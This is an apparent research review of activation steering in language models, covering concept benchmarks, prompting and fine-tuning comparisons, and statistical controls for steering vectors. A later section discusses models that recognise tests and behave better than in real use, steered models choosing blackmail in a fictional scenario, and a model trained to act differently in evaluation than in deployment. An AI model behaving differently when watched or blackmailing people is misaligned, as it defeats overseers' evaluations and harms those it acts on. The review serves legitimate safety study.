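| Personas | 62.5% | 62.7% | 93.6% |
| Experts | 54.7% | 78.6% | 96.5% |
| Moods | 99.0% | 99.0% | 96.9% |
| Average | 49.3% | 78.2% | 94.8% |

The paper treats these percentages as shares of concepts steered, which would mean the original recipe failed on about 260 of the 512. Strictly, they are shares of questions passed, so 50% could mean that steering works perfectly for half of the concepts or half the time for all of them.

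The original recipe's failures on fears are weak evidence that the model doesn't represent fears. Moving from the closing marker to the opening one, with nothing else changed, raised the score for fears from 10% to 75%, though it lowered the score for moods from 99% to 73%. This is strong evidence that some concepts look unsteerable only because of the recipe, as Billa argued about the choice of layer. But it also counts against the claim that the original method was universal, because an engineer who named a fear and followed the original recipe on this model would usually have failed, with no sign that a neighbouring token would have worked.

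The choice of token also affected scores more than the use of a Recursive Feature Machine (RFM) did. With the original token, the RFM scored 49% and a plain difference in means scored 42%. With tokens chosen by attention, the RFM scored 78% and the difference in means 74%. The simplest method with better tokens therefore beat the RFM with the original token by 25 percentage points.

Results on larger models are less tidy. The follow-up also tested two Llama models with 70 billion parameters:

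| Class | Llama 3.1 70B, 0/1 labels | Llama 3.1 70B, graded | Llama 3.3 70B, 0/1 labels | Llama 3.3 70B, graded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fears | 56.6% | 51.7% | 60.6% | 70.5% |
| Places | 88.8% | 81.7% | 89.4% | 93.7% |
| Personas | 90.1% | 76.3% | 79.0% | 87.6% |
| Experts | 87.5% | 70.0% | 63.5% | 71.2% |
| Moods | 91.8% | 82.9% | 81.2% | 92.2% |
| Average | 83.0% | 72.5% | 74.7% | 83.0% |

Graded labels helped the newer model and hurt the older one in every class. Tripling the training data raised the graded scores to 84% and 86%, still below the 8B model's 95%. UC San Diego quotes the original researchers as saying that "newer and larger LLMs were more steerable". That may be true with their method, but the ranking isn't a stable property of the models because it changes with the labels.

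The new recipe may also fit this benchmark too well, because Davarmanesh and colleagues compared several variants on the same 512 concepts that supply the headline figure. Choosing the token with the highest attention on any single training statement scored 78% both overall and on places. Choosing the token with the highest average attention across statements scored 73% overall and 53% on places. A sixth class of concept that wasn't used to choose between variants would be a fairer test of the 95% figure.

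### What keeping the best answer does

Keeping the best mark gives a vector several chances at each question, and it gives the judge several chances to make a mistake in the vector's favour. If the judge wrongly passes a share q of failed answers, and its mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one of k failed answers passes is

1 − (1 − q)^k

If q = 10% and each question is tried at ten strengths, the chance that the judge wrongly passes at least one answer is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. A vector that did nothing would then score 65% on average, and about one in eight such vectors would pass all five questions. With six strengths, the number the original recipe used on Llama 3.1 8B, the chance is 47%. These figures assume the judge's mistakes are independent. If the judge instead passes either all of the answers to a question or none of them, the chance stays at 10%.

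The scoring procedure doesn't guard against this. It chooses the steering strength using the same answers that it scores, and the follow-up's tables don't include an unsteered model to show how often the judge passes answers without steering. *Aggregate and conquer* does report a manual check of GPT-4o's scoring on a different task, translating programs from Python to JavaScript. Of 15 programs to which GPT-4o had given full marks, 14 ran and passed at least five test cases, and the other needed one extra bracket removed. This is some evidence that GPT-4o scores code reliably, but it doesn't show how often the judge wrongly decides that an answer expresses a love of Boston.

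The benchmark's lowest scores suggest that the judge was fairly strict, at least for some classes. The weakest combination of token and method scored 4.6% on fears, counting the best of six answers. Even if all those passes were mistakes, the judge wrongly passed only about 0.8% of individual answers, assuming independence. The same calculation gives at most about 2% for places, personas and experts. For moods, however, the lowest score was 49.6%, which is about what vectors that do nothing would score if the judge wrongly passed 10% of answers.

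These limits come from vectors that failed badly, and a near miss may be harder to judge. When Davarmanesh and colleagues steered Llama 3.1 8B towards a love of Columbus, the American city, its output expressed a wish to be a "master explorer" and discover Columbus's hidden routes. A judge could reasonably count that as a success or a failure.

The follow-up used ten strengths for graded labels and only six for 0/1 labels, but this difference does not seem to explain its gain. When the researchers ran the 0/1 labels with the wider range of strengths, the average stayed at 78%. Independent judging errors at a 10% rate should have raised it to about 86%. The score for places fell from 78% to 73%. Since the wider range contains the original six strengths, the answers or the marks must have changed between runs, so differences of a few points within a class mean little. The jump to 95% is much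 larger than that. Even if the judge gave a useless vector 65%, a score of 94.8% would imply that steering really worked on about 85% of questions.

Keeping the best mark for each question can also overstate how well a vector works, however good the judge is. Suppose a vector produces a fear of buttons on the first question only at strength 0.55, on the second only at 0.60, and so on through five strengths. The benchmark gives it 100%, although no single strength works on more than one question in five. An engineer using the vector on new prompts has to choose a strength without seeing the answers. *AXBENCH* (2025), a benchmark for steering and detecting concepts, measures how well that works by choosing the strength on some prompts and scoring on others.

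### The detectors beside linear ones

The *Science* paper's title also describes monitoring as universal. In the first version, Beaglehole and colleagues compared RFM detectors with linear ones on several datasets of hallucinations, which are false or invented statements by a language model. They report F1, which is 2PR / (P + R), where P is the share of flagged items that are correct and R is the share of true instances that the detector catches. A perfect detector scores 1. The table gives F1 for the best detector of each kind, using activations from Llama 3.1 8B.

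| Test set | Best F1 using an RFM | Best F1 using only linear methods |
|---|---|---|
| HaluEval | .939 | .934 |
| HaluEval, general subset | .721 | .711 |
| FAVA | .652 | .620 |
| HaluEval-Wild | .674 | .658 |

An RFM is part of the best detector on all four, as the paper points out, but the margins are small. On HaluEval, using an RFM both within layers and across them scores .939, while using ordinary linear regression at both stages scores .931. On FAVA and HaluEval-Wild, the reported spread is around ±.05, which is larger than the gap. The HaluEval-Wild test set has only 50 items, so the RFM's lead in accuracy there (70.2% against 68.6%) amounts to less than one item. The margins are also small for harmful requests, toxicity and untruthfulness, where the best detector using an RFM leads the best linear one on the same model by .003 to .017 (counting logistic regression as linear).

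Combining layers sometimes made a bigger difference. On the general subset of HaluEval, linear regression scored .617 using the best single layer and .711 using all layers. On HaluEval-Wild, though, the best single layer beat every combination. The detectors are good, but these results give little reason to think finding concepts in general requires a nonlinear method.

### A strength that depends on the text

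Some of the original researchers have since criticised using one fixed steering strength. Hsu, Beaglehole and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models*, write that it leads to "systematic under- or over-steering", and that even an exhaustive search may find a strength that doesn't work on new prompts. They add that researchers have mostly evaluated steering on tasks where a fixed strength works, such as changing sentiment or style, and that this has understated the problem.

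Their method keeps the direction d for each layer but computes the strength from the activation h:

h' = h + (c · [h, 1]) d

Here [h, 1] is the activation with a 1 added at the end, and c is a second learned vector. If c = (0.5, −0.25, 0.1), an activation of (1, 2) gets a strength of 0.5 − 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.1, and an activation of (3, 0) gets 1.6. This addresses a weakness of ordinary steering vectors, which push every text equally hard. But the engineer must supply examples of the desired output, while the original method needs only labelled prompts.

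Hsu and colleagues tested this on 11 tasks, including step-by-step arithmetic, translation and writing C++, in four models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. They tuned fixed-strength and variable-strength steering on ten examples per task and scored both on 50 other prompts. Variable strength scored higher than fixed strength in nearly every combination of model and task. Its average was also higher in all four models, whether the direction came from an RFM, logistic regression or a difference in means. This is a sounder test than keeping the best of several answers, but it includes none of the 512 concepts.

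Neither follow-up is independent. Radhakrishnan co-wrote both, as well as the original *Science* paper. The paper on variable strength shares three of its four authors with the *Science* paper, and Davarmanesh and colleagues thank Beaglehole and Belkin for discussions and feedback. An arXiv search for the 512-concept benchmark found no independent retest, only the original paper and the follow-up by Davarmanesh and colleagues. Outsiders could run one, since both teams have released their code.

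## Does steering still look general beside prompting and fine-tuning?

The study of 512 concepts built its vectors by prompting the model to adopt each role or mood, so an engineer who already has a working prompt may not need the vector. To find out whether steering adds anything, researchers have to compare it with prompting and fine-tuning on the same concepts.

*AXBENCH*, by Wu, Arora and colleagues, compared steering with prompting and fine-tuning on lists of 500 concepts. On a scale from 0 to 2, prompting scored 0.894 on average. LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of extra weights, scored 0.615, and difference in means, a steering method, scored 0.239. Later methods have narrowed the gap. By 2026 one had beaten prompting on the benchmark's own measure, but it did more damage to the model's other abilities.

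### How the benchmark scores an answer

The concepts come from lists of SAE features for Google's Gemma 2 models. Language models had labelled most of these features. The researchers sampled 500 labels for each of two layers in the 2- and 9-billion-parameter models. About two-thirds concern ordinary text, and the rest code or mathematics. Typical labels are "references to rental services and associated equipment" and "biographical information about a person". Nobody picked these concepts because they steer well, so the list is a better test of generality than a list of fears and personas. The list also favours SAEs, because every concept on it is already the label of an SAE feature.

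The supervised methods learn each concept from 72 responses that GPT-4o-mini wrote to include it and 72 ordinary responses that Gemma wrote. The prompting baseline instead puts an instruction before the user's request. GPT-4o-mini wrote this instruction, which is for Gemma to mention the concept even where it seems out of place.

Each steered model then answers ten everyday requests at 14 strengths. The researchers pick the best strength for each concept on five of the requests and score it on the other five. GPT-4o-mini marks every answer 0, 1 or 2 for how well it includes the concept (c), how closely it relates to the request (r) and how fluent it is (f). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

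score = 3 / (1/c + 1/r + 1/f)

The score is the harmonic mean of the three marks, so it is 0 if any mark is 0. One request was to explain natural selection, with "positive sentiments and descriptions of enjoyable experiences" as the concept. The prompted model compared nature to an artist chiselling a sculpture. It got 1 for the concept and 2 for each of the others, so its score was 3 / (1 + 0.5 + 0.5) = 1.5. With an SAE feature, the model declared natural selection "a resounding success" and praised the attendees. It got 1, 1 and 2, so its score was 3 / (1 + 1 + 0.5) = 1.2. A third answer, steered too weakly, left the concept out and got 0, 2 and 1, so its score was 0, although the ordinary average of its marks was 1.

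An answer with no zeros can only score 1, 1.2, 1.5 or 2, so if a method averages m, the share of its answers with no zeros is between m/2 and m. SAE features average 0.165, so their share is only 8% to 17%, compared with 12% to 24% for difference in means and 45% to 89% for prompting.

### Good detectors that steer badly

Wu and colleagues also tested most of the methods as detectors. The figures below are averages over the four layers.

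| Method | Steering score (0 to 2) | Detection (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| LoReFT | 0.741 | not tested |
| LoRA | 0.615 | not tested |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.543 | 0.938 |
| Difference in means | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| SAE feature with the matching label | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| SAE feature that best detects the concept | 0.157 | 0.917 |
| Linear probe | 0.098 | 0.940 |

Difference in means was the best detector, but its vectors steered poorly. Linear probes detected almost as well and steered worse than SAE features. Choosing the SAE feature that best separated the training examples raised the SAE method's detection AUROC from 0.695 to 0.917 but slightly lowered its steering score.

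A toy example shows how this can happen. Suppose the first entry of an activation records baseball plus the formality of the text, and the second records formality alone. The best detector is (1, −1), because subtracting the second entry removes formality and leaves baseball. But adding (1, −1) to an activation also lowers the second entry, so it changes how formal the text is. If the two groups of examples are equally formal, the difference in means is (1, 0), which changes only baseball. This may partly explain why difference in means steered better than probes. Tuning may be another reason. To save computing time, the researchers chose the probes' training settings by how well the probes detected concepts, but chose LoRA's by how well it steered.

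The detection test was also fairly easy. A classifier that only counts words scored 0.914, even though the test included hard negatives, such as passages that use a related word in a different sense. When only about 1% of passages contained the concept, the F1 score of difference in means at one layer fell from 0.918 to 0.711.

ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues introduced in the same paper, learns one direction w for both jobs. During training it gives each token a detection score, ReLU(h·w), averages the k highest scores in the text and adds that multiple of w to every activation:

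h' = h + (average of the k highest scores) · w

If k is 2 and four tokens score 3, 0, 1 and 0.5, each activation moves by 2w. Training adjusts w to make the example responses more likely and to shrink the scores outside the top k, here the 0.5. After training, an engineer adds αw, as with any steering vector. Difference in means uses the same intervention but scored less than half as high, so much of its weakness comes from how it finds the direction.

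ReFT-r1 came close to prompting in the smaller model (0.633 against 0.698 at the earlier layer), but only prompting improved with model size. In the 9B model, prompting scored about 1.07, while ReFT-r1 scored 0.630 at one layer and 0.401 at the other. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026) re-ran the prompting test on the 9B model with new prompts and got a similar score, 1.079 against the original 1.075.

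LoRA's score is a less reliable baseline. In *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026), a LoRA with a better-chosen learning rate scored 0.914 on the 2B model, compared with about 0.64 for the original. The distinction between steering and fine-tuning is also unclear. Wu and colleagues counted LoReFT as fine-tuning, although it learns changes to the activations at several layers and doesn't change the model's weights.

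### Choosing features by what they do

The poor result for SAE features drew the most replies. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) argued that the benchmark had used the wrong features. A feature's label describes what activates it, which may differ from what it makes the model write about. One feature in Gemma 2 2B activates on the word "primary". Turning it up moderately had no clear effect, and turning it up further made the model write "school school school", as if continuing from "primary". Another feature, which promotes the word "hair", made the model write a coherent sentence about a girl's messy hair.

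To find features of the latter sort, the researchers compute an output score. They use the logit lens to list the 20 tokens a feature promotes, run the model on the words "In my experience," and turn the feature up strongly. The score is the resulting increase in

P = (1 − r/V) · p

where p is the probability of the highest-ranked token on the list, r is its rank and V is the size of the vocabulary. If V is 100,000 and the token moves from rank 5,000, with almost no probability, to rank 1 with a probability of 0.8, the feature's output score is just under 0.8. The "hair" feature scored 0.81 and the "primary" feature 0.000005. High output scores were mostly found in later layers, and features that scored well as detectors rarely had them.

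These are the steering scores for the 9B model:

| | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE features, *AXBENCH* | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE features, Arad and colleagues, no filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE features with an output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| LoRA, *AXBENCH* | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Prompting, *AXBENCH* | 1.075 | 1.072 |

Arad and colleagues report that filtering improves SAE steering two- to threefold. But their unfiltered features already scored well above the published figures, so something else in their set-up helped too. Filtering multiplied the score of their own unfiltered features by 1.9 at layer 20 and by 1.2 at layer 31.

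The filter also drops concepts from the test without finding better features for them. In the team's random sample of features from all layers, a threshold of only 0.01 removed about 60% of them. If the stricter filter kept 40% of the concepts at layer 20, the other 60% would have averaged about 0.12. The filter is still useful because an engineer learns before steering that a feature probably won't work, but she then has to find another method for that concept. She can't count on combining features, because *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) found that steering with more of the top-ranked features at once did not steadily improve results, since weak and harmful features eventually outweighed the good ones.

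### New labels for old features

In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen blamed the low scores on the features' labels. Wu and colleagues had already acknowledged that bad labelling was partly responsible, because automatic labels tend to describe individual words and miss broader ideas. Jørgensen and Hansen instead used topic tags that users had added to posts on 11 Stack Exchange forums, on subjects from cooking to physics. For every feature and tag, they measured how well the feature's activity in a post predicted the tag.

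Their matching score is a version of F1 that counts false alarms more heavily. For a tag on 1% of posts, one false alarm counts as much as about ten misses. They chose this because users often don't tag minor topics, so a feature that fires on an untagged mention of Europe may be right. They then discarded tags with fewer than 50 posts and features with low output scores, and kept at most the 50 best feature-label pairs in each run.

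With labels from several forums, the selected features steered about as well as the LoRA in *AXBENCH*. Prompting also improved, so it stayed ahead overall. It probably improved because a label like "baseball" is easier to follow than a long automatic one. The features mostly caught up with prompting on the concept score, so most of the remaining gap came from answers that were less fluent or strayed from the request.

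This is good evidence that some SAE features steer well, but it doesn't show how many do. The benchmark used a random sample of labels, while Jørgensen and Hansen tested the best matches they could find. The selected features steered better than random ones even with their original labels, so part of the gain came from selecting good features rather than relabeling them. When Jørgensen and Hansen tested 100 random features with the original labels, their score was about as low as Wu and colleagues'. They also could not steer Llama 3.1 8B well with its SAEs. To estimate what share of concepts SAE features can steer, researchers would need to fix a list of topics before looking for matching features.

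Dropping concepts can unintentionally change a comparison. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) tried excluding concepts whose steered answers fell below a minimum score for fluency and relevance. When the minimum was raised from 1.4 to 1.5 out of 2, one method's average gain over the unsteered model went up from 96% to 119%, because the stricter minimum removed concepts that the method handled badly.

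Jørgensen and Hansen also criticise the judge. They list four answers that got 0 for the concept despite an apparent connection, including a house drawn out of the word "hypertrophy" for the label "training" and a code comment in Spanish for "spain". But three of the four also got 0 for fluency or relevance, so a higher concept mark would not have changed their overall scores. A better example is an answer that described Walt Disney as a mousey-looking bird who grew up among finches and sparrows, for a feature about ornithology. It got 0 for the concept and 1 for both fluency and relevance, so a concept mark of 1 would have raised its overall score from 0 to 1.

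Such errors make the absolute scores uncertain, but they would explain the gap only if the judge made more of them on steered text than on prompted text. In a small trial with Danish students, Jørgensen and Hansen found that people gave some higher marks than the judge did, but they found no clear sign that the judge favoured a method. Wu and colleagues had five people rate 30 answers each. The judge agreed with them about as well as they agreed with each other (correlations of 0.58 and 0.57), but that agreement was not especially strong.

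### A method that imitates the prompt

Newer methods have gained more by copying prompting than by searching for better features. In *Steer Like the LLM*, Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) treated a prompt as a kind of steering. They ran the same response through a model with and without the steering prompt and measured the difference in activations. The prompt changed the activations a lot at some tokens and hardly at all at others, whereas ordinary steering applies a vector with equal strength at every token.

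Their method, Prompt Steering Replacement (PSR), sets the strength separately for each token:

h' = h + α · ReLU(h·w + b) · z

Here z is the steering direction, and w and b determine how strongly to apply it. With w = (1, 0) and b = −1, the method adds 2αz to a token's activation of (3, 2) and nothing to an activation of (0.5, 2). Training can minimise the squared difference between the steered activations and those the prompt produces. It can also leave out responses in which the prompt failed, which gives PSR a chance to outperform the prompt it learned from. One version steers a single layer, and the other, A-PSR, steers all of them.

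In *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compared 23 methods, including both versions, on the benchmark's 500 concepts and the same two Gemma models. A-PSR beat prompting on the benchmark's overall score. They also measured eleven possible side effects, including loss of fluency and relevance, worse results on exam questions and mathematics, social bias, harmful answers to jailbreaks and refusals of harmless requests. For each, they divided the deterioration by the length of the scale, so a drop in relevance from 1.8 to 1.5 out of 2 counts as 0.15, and a drop in exam accuracy from 60% to 55% counts as 0.05. The overall side effect is the average of the eleven numbers.

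No activation steering method expressed the concepts more strongly than prompting without also having a larger average side effect. A-PSR raised the concept mark by 1.2 points in the smaller model and 1.3 in the larger, with average side effects of 0.11 and 0.12. The average weights eleven measures equally, which is arbitrary, so Yang and colleagues also tried a million random sets of weights. In more than 99.8% of them, no competing method beat prompting on both the concept and the side effects. When they drew weights that mostly favoured a few measures, the figure fell to 89% for the smaller model and 92% for the larger. The exceptions matter to someone who cares about only one or two side effects.

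The team also gave the models requests in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish after training the methods on English. The table shows how much each method raised the overall score compared with the unsteered model in the same language.

| Method | 2B, English | 2B, other languages | 9B, English | 9B, other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-PSR | 0.95 | 0.87 | 1.18 | 1.13 |
| Prompting | 0.84 | 0.85 | 1.03 | 0.98 |
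| One-sentence prompt | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.98 | 0.85 |
| LoRA | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.65 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.58 | 0.35 |
| Difference in means | 0.22 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| SAE feature | 0.07 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.09 |

A-PSR and prompting kept nearly all of their effect. ReFT-r1 lost more than a third of its effect in both models, and difference in means lost more than half in the smaller one. The concept usually still appeared, but the text got worse. With difference in means in the 2B model, the concept score gain stayed at 0.31, while the fluency loss grew from 0.26 to 0.58 points.

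This test and the English column of the language test used only 50 of the 500 concepts, all of them about ordinary text. The measures that took a lot of compute, such as mathematics and jailbreaks, also used 50. The researchers chose each method's strength using the same English requests they scored, which slightly inflates the scores of methods with an adjustable strength.

A-PSR's lead also depends on having enough training examples. With 24 per concept instead of 144, it raised the overall score by 0.63 in the smaller model and 0.91 in the larger, while prompting raised it by 0.79 and 1.06. Prompting needs only the concept's name, which is an advantage for a method meant to work on any concept a user types in.

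### Is prompting a fair baseline?

Jørgensen and Hansen call the comparison with prompting somewhat unfair, because developers train these models to follow instructions. They regard steering as "controlled damage" to a model and think it is more useful for research than for products. If turning up a feature makes the model write about baseball, that is evidence about what the feature does, even if a prompt would have worked better.

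Their objection is reasonable if the question is what a model represents, but much weaker if the claim is that steering gives practical control over any concept. An engineer who wants a model to write about baseball can ask it to, and she has no reason to ignore the model's training when choosing a method. Prompting also had no obvious advantage in tuning, since each steering method was tried at up to 14 strengths per concept, while prompting was limited to one instruction.

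A stronger model wrote the custom prompts, which may have given prompting an advantage. Yang and colleagues' one-sentence prompt helps test this because it is a fixed template with a blank for the concept. In the 9B model, it did almost as well in English as the custom prompts. In the 2B model it did clearly worse, so the stronger model's help mattered there.

Steering has advantages that the benchmark does not measure. An engineer can adjust its strength continuously, and it uses no prompt tokens, whereas the instructions in *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* took up 93 on average. Heyman and Vandeputte add that prompts are vulnerable to injection attacks, in which someone else's text overrides the instructions. These are good reasons to use steering in some cases, but they don't show that it works for more concepts. Steering also doesn't always have a stronger effect than prompting. In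 the 9B model, the one-sentence prompt raised the concept mark by 1.45 points in English, slightly more than A-PSR's 1.41, although the prompted answers strayed further from the requests.

Prompting also suits the benchmark's task unusually well, because every concept is a phrase and the model succeeds by mentioning it. Steering could be more useful where an instruction fails, for example because the model refuses or cannot identify the habit an engineer wants to remove. The 500 concepts include few such cases, if any. A-PSR may not help in these cases either, since it learns from responses in which a prompt has already worked.

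## Does a change in behaviour show that the vector carries the named concept?

The meaning of a steering vector matters much more in safety testing than in generating text about baseball, where the vector only has to work. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real use, so Anthropic has used steering vectors to suppress this recognition and then looked for worse behaviour. In 2026, a team at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, repeated the experiment on the open model GLM-5. According to an AI-generated news report by Smith, *UK AISI Team Finds Control Steering Vectors Skew GLM-5 Alignment Tests*, a vector built from two sentences about a bookshelf changed the model's behaviour about as much as a vector meant to suppress awareness of being tested.

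The bookshelf vector was a control, a vector that should have nothing to do with the behaviour under study. Researchers use controls to measure how much any similar intervention would change the behaviour. If the control changes it as much as the intended vector does, the change is no evidence that the intended vector carries its concept.

### The bookshelf vector

Following Anthropic's method, the team built steering vectors from pairs of sentences, such as one about a test and one about real use, and added the vectors at every layer. They then tested the steered model in a fictional scenario in which it could blackmail someone. They also gave it mathematics and tool-use tasks to check that steering had not damaged its general abilities.

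The control used the sentence "She placed the book on the bottom shelf" and the same sentence with "top". Steering towards "bottom" typically led to blackmail. Steering towards "top" led to no blackmail, and the model often wrote that it was in a test. General damage to the model can't easily explain this, because reversing the vector's sign reversed the effect. GLM-5 may have been so close to switching between blackmail and no blackmail in this scenario that many unrelated vectors could decide the outcome. The vector may also carry more than the position of a book, just as some vectors in the forty datasets carried a preference for the answer labelled A or B.

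Anthropic tested a vector called "Testing vs. Conversation" on Claude Opus 4.6. The model's system card, Anthropic's report on its testing, is quoted in *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread. It says that steering with this vector moderately increased misaligned behaviour in automated audits and made the model mention tests less often. The steered model misbehaved more than Claude Opus 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 did without steering, but less than Sonnet 4.5. Random controls had much smaller effects, which supports Anthropic's reading. But the other vectors for evaluation awareness also had much smaller effects, so a vector's label was not enough to predict what it would do.

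Anthropic also tried to measure the awareness itself in the blackmail test, using an "activation oracle", a model that answers questions about another model's activations. According to another quotation in Ivanov's thread, the unsteered model showed very high rates of unspoken awareness, and steering substantially reduced them. This is more direct evidence than a change in blackmail, but steering alters the activations that the oracle reads, so the oracle may partly be detecting the added vector.

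The most direct check uses a model whose behaviour in tests is known in advance. In *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act like They Are Deployed*, researchers trained a model to add type hints, which are optional annotations, to its Python code during evaluations but not in deployment. A steering vector then made the model act during an evaluation as if it were deployed. Such vectors can therefore have the intended effect, at least in a model trained to behave differently in the two settings.

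The GLM-5 result doesn't prove that Anthropic misread its own experiment. The models differ, and a vector from an unrelated pair of sentences may be a stricter control than a random one. Smith reports that the UK team still thinks Anthropic's experiments probably show a real tendency to behave differently in tests, but wants more work done before anyone relies on the results.

### How hard is it to beat a random direction?

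The usual control is a random direction scaled to the same length as the real vector. This control is often easy to outperform. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026), a random direction moved the judges' score for a behaviour by only about 0.007 units, even at 7.5 times the usual strength.

Random directions have little effect partly because, in a space with thousands of dimensions, a random direction is almost exactly at right angles to any given vector. Each activation in Qwen3 14B has 5,120 numbers, so the cosine similarity between a given vector and a random one is typically about 1/√5120, or 0.014. If the real vector has a larger effect than a random one, we know that not just any vector would do the same, but we don't know which of the real vector's properties produced the effect.

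In *STEERCHECK*, Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) designed a stricter test and fixed the rule for passing before they saw the results. They used contrasting pairs to build a difference-in-means vector against sycophancy in Qwen3 14B, and tested it on 128 questions with two possible answers. They measured how far steering moved the logit difference towards the desired answer.

They also changed what it means for two directions to be equally strong. Vectors of equal length can disturb a model by very different amounts, so the researchers adjusted each one until it had the same effect on unrelated text. They measured this with

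κ = average of Σ p log(p / p')

where p and p' are the probabilities of each next token without and with steering, and the average runs over neutral prompts. This quantity is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and it is zero if steering changes nothing. If steering turns a 50–50 choice between two tokens into 71–29, the divergence for that choice is about 0.10. Every direction in the test had a κ between 0.09 and 0.11.

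The real vector's average effect was 4.23. Luo and colleagues compared it with 320 directions from each of three families:

| Control family | How they made it | Effect exceeded by only 5% of the family | Directions that beat the real vector | Share with a cosine of at least 0.5 to the real vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Random numbers | 2.35 | 0 of 320 | 0% |
| Main subspace | Random mixtures of the eight directions along which activations vary most | 3.84 | 0 of 320 | 7.8% |
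| Sign-randomised | The original pairs, with a coin toss to decide which member of each pair counts as positive | 4.12 | 4 of 320 | 25.3% |

The strongest 5% of random directions had more than half of the real vector's effect, probably because the researchers had scaled up the random directions until they disturbed unrelated text as much as the real vector did.

If k of the 320 controls beat the real vector, the p-value is (k + 1)/321. For the first two families this is 1/321, or 0.009 after a correction for testing three families, which is just under the preset threshold of 0.01. In the sign-randomised family, four controls beat the real vector, which gives 5/321, or 0.016, so the vector failed. It would have passed if no more than two had beaten it.

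### Why the four winners resemble the real vector

The four sign-randomised directions that won had cosine similarities of 0.80 to 0.93 with the real vector. These high similarities follow from how the researchers built the family. Suppose every pair in the training set gave exactly the same difference d. The real vector would be d. If the coin came up heads for 55 of 100 pairs and tails for 45, the control would be (55 − 45)/100 · d, or 0.1d. This points in the same direction as d, so scaling it up to the required κ would turn it back into the real vector. With more tails than heads, it would become the real vector reversed.

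Real pairs differ from each other, so the controls vary more than this. Luo and colleagues show that the standard deviation of their cosine similarity with the real vector is approximately

A = rms(dᵢ · u) / rms(‖dᵢ‖)

where dᵢ is the difference for pair i, u is the real vector scaled to length 1, and rms is the root mean square. If each difference has a component of 3 along the real vector and 4 at right angles to it, its length is 5 and A is 0.6. In the layer that the researchers tested, A was 0.606 and the measured standard deviation was 0.577, about forty times the figure for random directions. The number of pairs cancels out of the formula, so collecting more of them doesn't solve the problem.

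The sign-randomised family contains many near-copies of the vector under test, so a few of them outperforming it is weak evidence against it. Luo and colleagues still counted the test as failed because they had set the rule in advance, and they recommended that papers report A and the spread of cosines alongside the p-value. Within the family, the rank correlation between a direction's effect and its cosine with the real vector was 0.94. This is good evidence that the vector's direction produces the effect, but it doesn't establish that the direction represents honesty, disagreement or any other concept.

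The second part of the rule concerned the questions on which steering worked worst. The seventh-lowest of the 128 effects was −1.5, so the vector pushed clearly the wrong way on at least seven questions. These are the anti-steerable inputs that Tan and colleagues found. The vector failed this part against all three families, but Luo and colleagues caution that they don't know how often a good vector would pass it.

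A vector for continuing English text in French passed the whole test in both Qwen3 14B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite, and one for making toxic text milder passed in DeepSeek but not in Qwen. None of these three results held under a more cautious check that slightly relaxed the assumption of fair coin tosses. Human raters found that steering improved factual correction in written answers from DeepSeek but not from Qwen. The LLM judge's ratings matched people's too poorly for the researchers to rely on them.

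Even a clear pass would not have ruled out the problem in GLM-5, because none of the three families includes a vector built for a different concept. To test whether a "baseball" vector represents baseball, an engineer should also compare it with vectors for cricket, sport in general and bookshelves.

### Different vectors with the same effect

Another difficulty is that many vectors can produce the same behaviour. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, start from the approximation that a small push changes the output logits by αJv, where v is the steering vector, α its strength, and J a matrix that records how strongly each logit responds to each entry of the activation. If some other vector v₀ satisfies Jv₀ = 0, then

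J(v + v₀) = Jv

and adding v₀ to the steering vector changes nothing in the output. In a toy model whose output depends only on the first of two entries, (2, 0) and (2, 5) have identical effects, although their cosine similarity is only 0.37. No experiment on the output could show which of them is the model's "real" direction for the concept. In statistics, a quantity that the data cannot pin down in this way is called non-identifiable.

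The argument is correct within its approximation, but J changes from prompt to prompt. A vector that has no effect on one prompt may have some effect on another, and the two vectors are interchangeable only if it has no effect on any prompt. There are also usually more output tokens than entries in an activation, so directions with exactly zero effect may not exist. Venkatesh and Kurapath rely on earlier work suggesting that many directions have almost no effect.

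The researchers tested the idea on five traits, including formality and truthfulness, in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 3B. Adding a random direction at right angles to the steering vector made little difference to the measured trait. The average effect size was 0.12 standard deviations in Llama and 0.13 in Qwen, and the researchers treated anything below 0.2 as negligible. But they gave the random direction a length of 1 without rescaling the steering vector to match. If the steering vector was much longer, adding the random direction would barely have changed it.

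Their second test compared the difference in means with the direction along which the activations varied most. The cosine similarity between the two ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, yet the resulting text differed by less than 0.27 standard deviations on every trait. This small difference is striking only if both vectors steered strongly, because the test compared one steered output with another, and two vectors with no effect would also count as equivalent. Braun and colleagues provide better evidence, because they measured each vector against the unsteered model and found that nearly unrelated vectors had similar effects on the same questions.

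Two vectors with the same label can also point in different directions if they are built from different examples. In *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis* (2026), researchers built two vectors for correct versus wrong answers, each from 80 pairs, but used a different kind of question for each. The resulting vectors pointed in different directions.

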